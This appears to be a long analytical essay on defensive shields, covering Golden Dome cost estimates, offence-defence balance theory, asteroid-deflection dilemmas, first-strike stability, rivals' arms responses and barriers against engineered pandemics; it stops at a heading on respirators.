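President Trump first put the price at $175 billion, and Guetlein puts it at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly meeting the executive order would cost $1.2 trillion. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute had already published estimates from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion, according to a SpaceNews report quoted by the Association of Air Force Missileers. Harrison explained in War on the Rocks that the cost depends on how much of the country the system covers, which threats it must stop and how well it must survive attack.

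| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guetlein, March 2026 | $185 billion | The Pentagon's own design, most of it unpublished, over ten years |
| CBO, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | A hypothetical national system over 20 years, with 7,800 orbiting interceptors |
| CBO, without orbiting interceptors | $448 billion | The rest of the same system over 20 years |
| Harrison, September 2025 | $252 billion to $3.6 trillion | Designs of very different size and ambition, over 20 years |

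Most of the gap between the official estimate and CBO's seems to come from the orbiting interceptors. Guetlein's official estimate averages $18.5 billion a year, and CBO's averages about $22 billion without those interceptors. The comparison is rough because spending would vary from year to year, and the official figure may leave out weapons that the armed services buy from their own budgets. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing its design. It has refused CBO's requests for briefings, while Guetlein complains that outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of the design.

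The space-based interceptors in CBO's estimate would cost $743 billion over 20 years and could engage only ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. According to the CBO details quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, each satellite would cost an average of $22 million and last about five years, so the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit. Launch would make up less than 5 per cent of the cost of this layer. The satellites alone would come to $660 billion, or $66 billion for every missile they could engage at once. CBO also warned that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they already have.

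A defence aimed only at small states might need fewer orbiting interceptors, as C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) noted. It might not need any if it used ground-based interceptors, which can last 20 years or more and, unlike orbiting ones, do not spend most of their time on the wrong side of the planet. However, ground-based interceptors cannot reach most missiles during the boost phase.

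### Price per shot and value saved

Interceptors launched from land or sea can also cost more than their targets. The SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched interceptor that hits its targets in space, costs nearly $30 million. A modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while an Iranian Shahed attack drone is commonly estimated to cost $20,000 to $50,000. Firing one Patriot at each of the 1,835 drones that the United Arab Emirates had reported by 10 March 2026 would have cost more than $7 billion, while the drones were worth perhaps $40 million to $90 million. Defenders therefore try to use guns, aircraft and cheaper missiles against drones, and keep their best interceptors for ballistic missiles.

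During a war, the number of interceptors in stock can matter more than money. CNN reported that in the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, American forces fired more than 100 interceptors from THAAD, a system that protects areas against ballistic missiles. That was about a quarter of the American stock, and the United States expected to receive only about a dozen new ones that year. Interceptors ran short in July 2026, during the next war with Iran, and a bigger defence budget could not have replaced them within weeks.

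It can still make sense to fire an expensive interceptor at a cheap weapon. For a single shot, the useful comparison is between the cost of the interceptor and the damage it is likely to prevent. If a $4 million interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a drone that would do $50 million of damage to a refinery, firing it prevents an average of $40 million in damage, whatever the drone's price. If interceptors are in short supply, the defender instead has to weigh that benefit against the protection the same interceptor could give to something else later.

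Costlow, a former Pentagon official, applies this reasoning to the whole shield. If the United States stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for major cities, he argues, no sensible person would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the missiles. He notes that an aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion and that a much cheaper weapon could presumably sink it, yet nobody applies Nitze's third condition to carriers. He would consider cost among other factors but would not reject a defence that worked and could survive on cost alone.

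Costlow also notes that the condition assumes an opponent who knows the ratio, wants to spend more, is able to, and does not already feel sure of getting through the defense. These assumptions may not hold. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's by most estimates, so the United States could afford to spend $50 for every dollar North Korea added, but it could not do this for long against China.

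But Costlow's argument mainly addresses the value of a shield, which is a separate question from the cost of extending it. A defence that would reliably stop 200 missiles might well be worth $1 trillion. But if an opponent could cancel it by building another 200 missiles for $4 billion, the United States would be buying only a few years of protection. Nitze wanted to know whether a shield's benefit would last after the other side had responded. His condition is most useful against a rich opponent with time to build, and matters much less during an attack.

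### The offence-defence balance

Political scientists ask the same question about war in general. The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given the technology and resources available. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis proposed two ways to measure it. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which is essentially the cost-exchange ratio. The other is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces both sides already have.

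Jervis was mainly interested in how the balance between attack and defence affects peaceful states. When defence is cheaper, a government can protect itself without building forces large enough to frighten its neighbours, and arms races tend to slow down. Each country needs larger forces to feel safe when attack is cheaper, even if none of them wants a war.

The balance between attack and defence can be hard to judge in advance. European generals in 1914 expected offensives to win quickly, but machine guns, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders the advantage for most of the First World War. Jervis observed that many governments prepared for another defensive war afterwards, but Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940.

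#### When both sides invest more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more in the same technology, the investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later. They called this offensive-then-defensive scaling. For example, if two small armies face each other along a long border, the invader can probably find an unguarded stretch. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually guard the whole border.

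Software flaws give a simple numerical example. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability q, independently. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found and fixed it, so each flaw is usable with probability q(1 − q). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

1 − [1 − q(1 − q)]¹⁰.

This chance is about 61 per cent when both sides search a little and q is 10 per cent, and it rises to 94 per cent when q is 50 per cent. With much more searching, it falls to 61 per cent when q is 90 per cent and to about 10 per cent when q is 99 per cent. The defender eventually wins because the program has a limited number of flaws to fix. If programmers keep adding flaws as they write new code, the defender may never win.

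Missile defence does not have a similar limit. If a defence always stops the same percentage of missiles, an attack 100 times as large gets 100 times as many through, even if the defender also has 100 times as many interceptors. A build-up on both sides therefore makes the outcome worse for cities. It would favour the defender only if the extra spending raised the percentage stopped, perhaps by paying for much better sensors.

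#### Covering every target

A common argument for the attacker's advantage is that a defender must protect every target, while the attacker can choose one. Suppose a country has 50 cities, each needing its own short-range interceptors, and an enemy has ten missiles that it could aim at any of them. The defender needs ten interceptors at each city, or 500 in all. If the enemy adds an eleventh missile, the defender needs another 50 interceptors. Most of these interceptors will be at the wrong city when the attack comes, just as most orbiting interceptors will be over the wrong part of the Earth.

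The attacker does not always have the advantage. A longer-range interceptor that can protect several cities reduces the number of interceptors needed, if it can still identify the warheads. Sometimes the attacker also has to cover every target. Suppose an enemy must destroy 100 missile silos and has one accurate warhead for each. The defender secretly assigns 20 perfectly reliable interceptors to 20 of the silos. Because the enemy doesn't know which silos are defended, it must aim a second warhead at each of the 100 to be sure of destroying them all, so 20 interceptors force it to add 100 warheads. A government defending cities cannot use this method.

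Attackers can also face a long series of obstacles. A terrorist who wants to release a pathogen may have to obtain it, grow it, store it and spread it, and the police can stop the attack by detecting any one of these steps.

#### How often the balance changes

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that a new technology usually helps both attackers and defenders, so people should not assume that the next one will favour attackers. Weapons have become far more powerful over the past few centuries, but the share of people who die in war has risen and fallen without a clear upward trend. Computer attackers have also gained far better tools, yet computers remain useful.

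Fortification fits this pattern quite well. When a French army invaded Italy in 1494, its cannon quickly broke down high stone walls that had withstood long sieges. Italian engineers responded with low, thick ramparts backed by earth, and within a few decades sieges were again slow and expensive. But the new ramparts came too late for the towns that fell in the meantime. A temporary advantage for attackers could be enough to cause a catastrophe if the weapon were an engineered pandemic.

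Death rates are also an indirect measure of the balance between attack and defence. They depend on whether people want to attack and what they fear in return, as well as on how easily an attack would succeed. A weapon that almost nobody dares to use causes few deaths, even if it strongly favours the attacker. And an average over a long period is a poor guide to an event so destructive that it could happen only once.

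Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Tabarrok's claim. They shifted the balance sharply towards attack in 1945, when one aircraft with one bomb could destroy a city, and eighty years later no country can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. Yet wars since 1945 have killed a much smaller share of the world's population than the two world wars did, and many strategists attribute this partly to fear of retaliation.

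## Whether building a shield creates new dangers

If fear of retaliation has helped prevent nuclear war, a shield that weakens retaliation could make war more likely. Critics also argue that research on shields produces new weapons, that an automatic shield could attack what it protects, and that rivals respond by building more missiles.

### Weapons as a by-product

Arthur C. Clarke suspected that the technology for a total missile defence would also produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with ballistic missiles. His forecast seemed to fit SDI's Project Excalibur, in which researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried to make a laser powered by a nuclear bomb.

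The designers planned to surround the bomb with up to fifty metal rods, each aimed at a different missile. X-rays from the explosion would excite the atoms in each rod, and the rod would emit a narrow beam of X-rays just before it disintegrated. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the beam would make the outer fraction of a millimetre of the missile's skin explode, sending a shock wave through the rest. A laser in orbit would be an easy target, because it could defend itself only by firing, which would destroy it. Edward Teller therefore wanted to keep the lasers on submarines and launch them when Soviet missiles took off.

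Livermore tested the laser underground in Nevada and reported success. But the reflectors that measured the beam could also glow from the bomb's heat, so the early results proved little. A test with better instruments in December 1985 found at most a tenth of the predicted output. The government stopped developing the laser as a weapon in 1988.

By then its supporters had pointed out another use. Lowell Wood told Congress that an X-ray laser could attack any object in space, including Soviet X-ray lasers. According to the American Physical Society's 1987 review, attacking satellites would be easier than missile defence because a satellite takes less energy to damage than a missile, follows a predictable path, and stays exposed for much longer than the few minutes of a missile's boost phase. A working X-ray laser would have been a serious threat to any shield in orbit.

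Excalibur was a less terrible by-product than Clarke predicted. The atmosphere absorbs X-rays, so Excalibur could have attacked a city only as an ordinary nuclear bomb. Teller promoted a version a million times more powerful, which was supposed to burn through the atmosphere, but nobody had worked out the theory in detail.

Interceptor rockets have the same second use. *Strategic Defenses* (Fetter, 1994) pointed out that an effective orbiting interceptor is necessarily also a capable anti-satellite weapon, even against warning and communications satellites in high orbits. In 2008 the US Navy used a modified SM-3 interceptor to destroy a failing American spy satellite. A country that loses its warning satellites may not know whether it is under nuclear attack, so the danger is serious even if it falls well short of Clarke's forecast.

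Excalibur also did political harm, whether or not it worked, by giving Livermore a reason to oppose a ban on nuclear tests. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the laboratory, thought that finishing the laser might take another 100 to 1,200 tests.

### The asteroid deflection dilemma

Clarke supported defence against asteroids, but the astronomer Carl Sagan thought such a defence could be more dangerous than the asteroids. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, estimated that the impact of an asteroid at least 1.5 kilometres across would release the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people. Impacts of this size happen about once in 500,000 years, so the chance of one in the next century was about 1 in 5,000.

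At the time, the most widely discussed way to deflect an asteroid was to set off a series of nuclear explosions beside it. Sagan and Ostro argued that the same method could push a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. This would be harder than pushing a dangerous one away, though not by orders of magnitude. They and two colleagues calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could make the asteroid 1991 OA hit the Earth in 2070. Among the large asteroids then known, only about one a century would pass close enough to use. But once astronomers had catalogued all the large asteroids, of which there were probably about 2,000, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one.

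Sagan and Ostro said the probability of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than that of a natural impact. Their argument holds even if misuse is rare, because a system that stopped every natural impact would still do more harm than good if someone was likely to misuse it more than once in 500,000 years. They recommended surveying the sky and developing the means of deflection only after finding an asteroid on a collision course, which would probably still leave decades to act. Comets from the outer solar system might give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against them was probably unaffordable and would create even worse risks.

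Later surveys have strengthened the case for waiting. If astronomers have found 95 per cent of the large asteroids and none of those will hit the Earth in the next century, the chance of an impact from the remaining 5 per cent in that time is only about 1 in 100,000. The surveys also give a potential attacker a much longer list of asteroids to choose from.

#### Why an asteroid makes a poor weapon

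*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argues that hardly anyone would want such a weapon. An asteroid would take months or years to arrive, astronomers everywhere could see it coming, and the damage might extend to the attacker's own country. Anyone able to move an asteroid could make other weapons of mass destruction more cheaply. Aiming one at the Earth is also harder than deflecting one, because a deflected asteroid can miss in any direction. Other countries could also deflect the asteroid after an attacker had redirected it.

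This reply is convincing for governments with ordinary military aims. Sagan and Ostro were more worried about a Hitler or a religious fanatic, who might not care about the consequences. Such a person would still need an advanced space programme, and would probably find a pathogen easier to obtain. The argument that defenders could push the asteroid off course again is weaker, because it works only if they already have the technology. It therefore conflicts with Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait, and supports developing deflection openly in several countries.

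NASA tested a method without explosives on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid orbiting a larger one, Didymos. If Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, each orbit would have become about 7 minutes shorter. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas et al., 2023) reports that it became 33 minutes shorter. The extra change came from debris thrown out by the crash, which pushed the asteroid in the opposite direction, as exhaust pushes a rocket. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (2023) puts the total push at between 2.2 and 4.9 times the spacecraft's own momentum, depending on the mass of Dimorphos.

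DART showed that a spacecraft can move a small asteroid, but it did not show that anyone can steer one towards a target. In March 2026 NASA announced that the crash had also changed the asteroid pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun by a fraction of a second. Space.com's *NASA's asteroid-smashing DART spacecraft hit so hard* gives the change in speed as 11.7 thousandths of a millimetre per second. At that rate the pair drifts about a kilometre a year from where it would otherwise have been, while the Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres across. Debris from the impact also makes the strength of the push hard to predict, which is a bigger problem for an attacker than for a defender. A push twice as strong as planned will usually make a deflection safer, but it would probably make an attacker miss.

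ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) reports that a European probe has reached Dimorphos to study the effects of the crash. Its findings should improve predictions of how asteroids respond to impacts, which will help anyone who wants to move one, for whatever purpose.

Deflecting very large asteroids, or those found late, might still require nuclear explosives. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* considers how a nuclear deflection programme might affect nuclear disarmament and the use of nuclear weapons in war. It concludes that the programme would probably increase the overall risk, but with little confidence, because it is unclear whether nuclear weapons make major wars worse or help to prevent them.

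### The autoimmune objection

Joy had a different worry about Drexler's active shield, that "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system mistakes the body's own cells for invaders and attacks them. Drexler's machines would have to distinguish harmless from dangerous across every species on Earth, and they would act automatically.

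Much simpler defences have already harmed what they were meant to protect. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later another Patriot destroyed an American fighter and killed its pilot. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers.

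The danger depends more on whether the shield repeats the same mistake than on how often it makes mistakes. Suppose Freitas's defensive machines, which would inspect about 3 × 10²⁶ cells a year, wrongly destroyed one cell in a trillion at random. They would kill 3 × 10¹⁴ cells, about as many as there are in ten human bodies. Spread across all living things, these losses would do no noticeable harm. But if the machines misidentified a wheat protein as part of a replicator, they could destroy every wheat plant they inspected.

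A designer could answer Joy in several ways:

- Factories could make the defensive machines, which would have no ability to copy themselves, so a faulty batch could not multiply.
- The machines could attack only objects with a feature that no living thing has, such as a diamond casing.
- Several independently designed machines could have to agree before any of them attacked.
- The machines could need a regular supply of an artificial fuel, so that people could stop them by withholding it.

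Given these precautions, the claim that "nothing could prevent it" is too strong, but each one weakens the shield. Machines that cannot copy themselves may run out during a large outbreak. An attacker could build replicators without a diamond casing, or cut off the shield's fuel. If several machines have to agree before acting, a replicator can get through by fooling just one. A shield designed more carefully to spare living things is likely to let more replicators through.

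Drexler's plan to test shields in sealed laboratories and then in space would catch some errors. But no test site could contain every species, and an attacker could design a replicator to resemble a common species. Joy's objection is therefore serious against a shield that covers the whole biosphere, but much weaker against a defence that people can introduce in one place and switch off if it goes wrong.

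### First-strike stability

In a crisis between nuclear powers, first-strike stability means that neither side gains by attacking first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads in silos and a shield that can stop 100. One country fires everything at the other's silos. The victim's shield stops 100 warheads, and the other 900 each destroy one of the victim's warheads. The victim fires the 100 it has left, and the attacker's shield stops them all.

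The attacker's cities are unharmed, and the victim can no longer retaliate. Both governments know this in advance, so even if neither wants to fight, each has reason to fear that the other will strike first, and therefore a reason to strike first itself.

The result depends on how many warheads survive and how many the shield can stop:

warheads that arrive in retaliation = warheads that survive − warheads the shield stops.

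If a first strike destroys 90 per cent of the warheads in silos, but none on submarines at sea, the attacker can expect the following retaliation:

| Forces on each side | Survive the first strike | Stopped by the shield | Arrive in retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 warheads in silos, no shield | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 in silos, with a shield | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 500 in silos and 500 on submarines, with a shield | 550 | 100 | 450 |
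| 10,000 in silos, with a shield | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

A country has no incentive to strike first if enough of its opponent's weapons would survive to retaliate. The usual way to protect weapons is to put them on submarines, but moving missiles around on trucks and keeping bombers ready to take off quickly also help. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a RAND study, concluded that stability depends more on the types of weapon and where they are based than on how many there are. It warned that cutting arsenals without better basing could make a first strike more tempting. A shield adds to this problem, because one that makes little difference against 10,000 warheads can stop all retaliation from a force of 1,000.

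#### Fetter's calculation

Fetter made a more realistic estimate for the smaller forces that the United States and Russia planned in the early 1990s. He assumed a limited shield with about 1,000 interceptors in orbit and 500 on the ground, in which each layer stopped 90 per cent of the missiles or warheads it could engage. He then counted the warheads that would survive an enemy first strike and get through:

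| Warheads remaining | Russia, peacetime | Russia, crisis | United States, peacetime | United States, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| After a first strike | 800 | 1,600 | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| After the orbiting interceptors | 260 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,300 |
| After the ground-based interceptors | 30 | 540 | 130 | 900 |

The figures are higher in a crisis because more submarines are at sea and bombers are ready to take off. After a surprise attack in peacetime, Russia could deliver only about 30 warheads, despite its submarines.

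A shield meant for attacks of about 100 warheads could stop many more in a retaliatory strike, partly because more of its orbiting interceptors would be in range. A small attack could come from a single place, which would leave most interceptors out of range, while retaliation would come from several places over a longer time. The defender could also accept letting more warheads through. Suppose that each of two layers has 300 interceptors, and each interceptor has a 54 per cent chance of hitting. Against 100 warheads, the defender can fire three interceptors at each warhead in each layer and destroy about 99. Against 600, it can fire each interceptor at a different warhead and destroy about 320.

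Fetter concluded that deep cuts in nuclear weapons were incompatible with even limited national shields, but he based his estimate on a shield that works far better than the American ground-based system has in tests. Even 30 Russian warheads aimed at the most crowded American cities could kill five to ten million people, and no sane president would accept those deaths in order to strike first.

But a government that fears an attack has to plan for the possibility that its enemy's shield will work, even if it is untested. A leader planning to strike first would have to trust that untested shield, so it may frighten the rival more than it emboldens its owner. The rival could respond by keeping more weapons ready to fire at short notice, which would increase the risk of an accidental launch.

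#### When a shield helps stability

The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* blames instability on the absence of defences. A country that expects to lose its missiles in an attack has a reason to fire them early, and a defence would allow it to wait. This is a good argument for protecting only missile silos, which makes retaliation more certain, but a national shield can also stop the other side's retaliation.

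Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that nationwide defences on either side would generally weaken stability. They thought that some level of defence might stop accidental launches and small attacks without weakening it, but that SDI's first phase seemed to exceed that level.

A shield in orbit creates a further problem because it can itself be worth attacking first. If two countries had such shields and both were fragile, the one that fired first could destroy the other's shield and keep its own. Kogut reports in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that nearly 7,000 scientists signed a pledge to refuse SDI money. The campaign warned in its letter that space weapons would "both threaten and invite a first strike", though it went too far in predicting that they would inevitably lead to nuclear war.

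If both sides had complete shields, neither could destroy the other with missiles, but getting there safely would be difficult. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, thought that a stable transition was possible, but less likely if the defences were vulnerable or if both countries kept deploying weapons that could destroy silos while leaving their own forces unprotected.

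### How rivals respond

Governments often say they are building weapons because of another country's shield. They may mean it, but blaming a rival is also a convenient way to justify weapons they want anyway. Better evidence comes from when the work began and whether the weapons are designed to get past a defence.

American multiple warheads, which Bethe's group cited as a response to Soviet missile defence, fit this test only in part. The first land-based missile to carry them, Minuteman III, entered service in 1970. Multiple warheads also allowed the Air Force to attack more targets at little extra cost, which helps explain why the government kept deploying them after the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union deployed its own in the mid-1970s, when the treaty already limited American defences. Missile defence encouraged the technology's early development, but it does not explain how many warheads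 the two countries built.

Britain is a clearer case. Its government responded to Moscow's missile defences by spending about £1 billion on Chevaline, a system of decoys and hardened warheads intended to get its submarine missiles through them. Chevaline entered service in 1982. Engineers made room for the decoys by reducing the number of warheads on each missile from three to two, so this expensive response to a shield did not increase the number of warheads.

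#### Russia after the ABM Treaty

The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia's parliament had made its approval of START II depend on the ABM Treaty, so the link between the two treaties predated the American withdrawal. However, START II had never entered into force, and many Russian politicians disliked it for other reasons.

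In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons that he described as a response to American missile defences and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They included Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres towards its target at high speed, Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. The designs support his explanation, since a torpedo or a low-flying cruise missile avoids interceptors in space.

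The explanation is less convincing because the American shield could stop at most a tiny fraction of Russia's existing missiles. Russian planners may have feared a much larger shield later, but the new weapons also brought prestige and something to bargain with. Soviet engineers had begun working on gliders in the 1980s, so SDI may have had more to do with Avangard than the events of 2002 did. The treaty's end did not start a general build-up either. The United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed warheads in 2002 and again in 2010.

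#### China's build-up

China has more reason to worry about a limited shield, because its nuclear force was small for decades. In 1994 Fetter counted only four Chinese missiles with intercontinental range. He noted that in the 1960s, when the superpowers were developing their first missile defences, China started work on multiple warheads, decoys and a weapon that would travel part of an orbit before coming down. China took decades to deploy multiple warheads, so this early research did not lead to a rapid build-up.

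The large increase came much later. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. In 2021 independent researchers found about 300 new silos in satellite photographs. That year China also tested a glider that travelled most of the way around the world. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south and avoid defences that face north, so China probably developed it partly because of missile defence.

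The new silos are harder to explain this way. China began building them almost twenty years after the United States left the ABM Treaty, when the American shield was still small. By then China had also become much richer, its relations with the United States had worsened, and its leaders may have wanted to deter American intervention in a war over Taiwan. More silos would also help its missiles survive a first strike. Interceptors make that more important, because the surviving missiles would have to get past them, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much missile defence influenced the decision to build the silos.

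#### Reactions to Golden Dome

In a joint statement of May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing". The Chinese foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon it, and North Korea warned that it could turn space into a nuclear battlefield. The Kremlin's spokesman called the shield a matter for the United States but said it would require talks about strategic stability. In September Putin offered to observe the limits of New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026. He warned that American interceptors in space could change his mind.

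These statements show that Golden Dome makes arms control harder, but not that it has caused a build-up. Russia announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025, years after it started developing them. New missiles usually take a decade or more to design and deploy, and Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors have not yet flown. The earliest sign of a real response would probably be additional warheads on existing missiles, which take much less time to add.

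### Shared and negotiated defences

Reagan hoped that sharing SDI's technology would calm Soviet fears. In June 1992 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin went further and agreed to explore a joint system against limited attacks. Fetter doubted that such cooperation could help. If the two countries still wanted to deter each other, a shared shield would weaken the retaliation they relied on. If they no longer wanted to, the shield would be unnecessary, because they could prevent accidental launches more cheaply, for example with better locks on their weapons.

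This leaves out the possibility that two countries want to remain vulnerable to each other but not to a third. They could operate a joint shield that either could switch off, but Fetter thought it would then be unavailable in a crisis, when accidental launches are most likely. A simpler solution is to agree on a maximum number of interceptors, large enough to stop a North Korean attack but much too small to stop Russian or Chinese retaliation.

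The Heritage Foundation's *A Timetable for Deploying A Strategic Defense* proposed a negotiated transition in which both superpowers would build defences. It also called for a guarantee that American missiles could get through Soviet defences until the transition was complete. Soviet negotiators would presumably have asked for the same guarantee, and both governments would then have had to limit the defences they were building.

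Limits on ground-based interceptors are easier to trust than limits on orbiting ones, because inspectors can count the silos and new silos take years to build. Fetter calculated that about a dozen large rockets could put 1,000 small interceptors into orbit, so a country with a production line could expand an orbiting shield quickly. Launches are now much cheaper and more frequent. An agreement that allowed even a few hundred orbiting interceptors would also need to limit how many more each country could build and store.

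## Physical and medical barriers against engineered disease

Unlike a missile shield over cities, a barrier against a contagious disease can leak a good deal and still work. How much it can leak depends on how contagious the disease is.

### The transmission threshold

Epidemiologists write R for the average number of people each case infects. If barriers prevent a share c of those infections, the outbreak shrinks when

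R × (1 − c) < 1, which means c > 1 − 1/R.

If each case would infect ten people, for example, barriers have to cut transmission by more than 90 per cent for an outbreak to shrink. Textbooks usually give a figure of 12 to 18 infections per case for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, in a population without immunity.

| Infections per case, no barriers | Cut needed | Infections per case after a 75% cut |
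|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.5 |
| 15 | 93% | 3.75 |

Unlike a missile, a disease has to get past the barrier again every time it spreads. If 1,000 people are ill and each infects 0.9 others on average, the next round has 900 cases, the one after that has 810, and the whole outbreak totals 1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,000. At 0.5 infections per case the total is only 2,000, so it is worth pushing transmission well below one infection per case.

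A barrier that slows an epidemic without stopping it still gains time. If each round of infection takes five days and R is 3, cases double about every three days. Cutting transmission by 60 per cent lowers R to 1.2, and cases then double about every 19 days.

Several weak barriers can combine into a strong one. If masks, cleaner air and the isolation of patients each halve transmission, together they reduce it to an eighth, enough to stop a disease with an R below 8. As with the layers of a missile shield, this works only if the barriers fail independently. Masks and clean air at work, for example, both leave the home unprotected. If 30 per cent of infections happen at home, perfect protection everywhere else reduces an R of 3 to 0.9, but an R of 10 only to 3.

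### Where the threshold does not help

Some pathogens, most famously anthrax, hardly spread between people. Anthrax victims are infected by the original release, so there is no chain of infection to break, and leakage through a defense matters much as it does with warheads. Antibiotics can still save many victims if treatment starts early.

Several releases at once would start a larger outbreak without changing R. An outbreak that begins with 100 times as many infections has skipped nearly seven doublings, or about three weeks if cases double every three days. Contact tracers would soon fall behind. If the releases involved different pathogens, each pathogen would also need its own test and vaccine.

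The threshold also applies only to infections that people pass to one another. An organism that lives in soil, water or wild animals can keep infecting people after they have stopped infecting each other. Mirror bacteria might behave like this, and they might also infect crops, which masks can't protect.

People have to know about a disease before they change their behaviour. HIV spread for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981. A similarly slow infection could reach a large part of the population before anyone put on a mask.

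### General and specific barriers

Respirators, ventilation, air filters and germicidal lamps work even when no one has identified the pathogen. People can make and install them years in advance, so the delay in an emergency comes mostly from handing out respirators and switching on equipment. It is also hard for an attacker to engineer a pathogen that evades them. A high-efficiency (HEPA) filter removes 99.97 per cent of particles 0.3 micrometres across, and an even higher share of larger and smaller ones.

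Tests, vaccines and most drugs are specific to a pathogen. Laboratories can design a genetic test within days of reading a pathogen's genome, but making enough tests for a whole country takes weeks or months. A vaccine takes longer. An existing drug may work immediately, but a new one usually takes years. An attacker might also choose or alter a pathogen so that known medicines do not work. Until effective tests, vaccines and drugs are available, protection therefore has to come from barriers that work against any pathogen.

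### Esvelt's plan

*Delay, Detect, Defend*, by the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022), sets out a programme for defending against engineered pandemics. Esvelt expected that within a decade tens of thousands of people would each be able to start a pandemic alone, if researchers kept identifying viruses that could cause one. He thought nobody had credibly identified such a virus yet.

The forecast assumes that published methods and commercial services can replace most of the skill that laboratory work used to require. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, provides evidence for and against the forecast. It wanted to commit mass murder and recruited a trained virologist, which shows that one group can have both the motive and the training, but its biological attacks failed.

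The "delay" part of the plan covers prevention. Esvelt proposed a treaty, modelled on nuclear test bans, that would prohibit experiments to identify which viruses could cause pandemics. He wanted laboratories to carry insurance against catastrophic accidents and misuse. He also wanted every company that makes DNA to screen its orders, which he estimated could reduce unauthorised access to dangerous viruses more than a hundredfold.

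"Detect" means looking for new pathogens before doctors notice them. "Defend" means preventing infection, mainly with protective equipment and germicidal light. Esvelt planned to give the best equipment to the people who supply food, water, power, policing and health care, rather than to everybody, so that society could keep working while others stayed at home. He estimated that this group, including workers in critical manufacturing, was about 10 per cent of the United States population.

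#### Looking for unknown pathogens in sewage

Health agencies already test sewage for known viruses, but these tests, though sensitive, find only the genetic sequences they target. Esvelt recommended instead sequencing all the genetic material in sewage from airports and aircraft. A computer would then look for any fragment whose share was growing exponentially, since every pandemic grows exponentially at some stage. He estimated in 2022 that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic worldwide network might cost only tens of millions. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, now called SecureBio Detection, works on this method. It is part of SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded.

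A new virus is hard to detect in sewage because nearly all the genetic material there comes from other sources. Suppose the virus contributes one fragment in ten million when 1 per cent of people have it. Sequencing a billion fragments would then turn up about 100 from the virus. If only one person in 10,000 had it, the same amount of sequencing would turn up about one.

Ten times as much sequencing would reveal the outbreak at a tenth of the size, or 3.3 doublings earlier. That gains ten days if cases double every three days, but more than three years if they double every year. The method is therefore most valuable against slow, silent infections like HIV, which doctors are also the least likely to notice. For a fast respiratory virus it might gain only a week or two, and that time would be lost unless governments had already agreed how to respond.

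### Respirators

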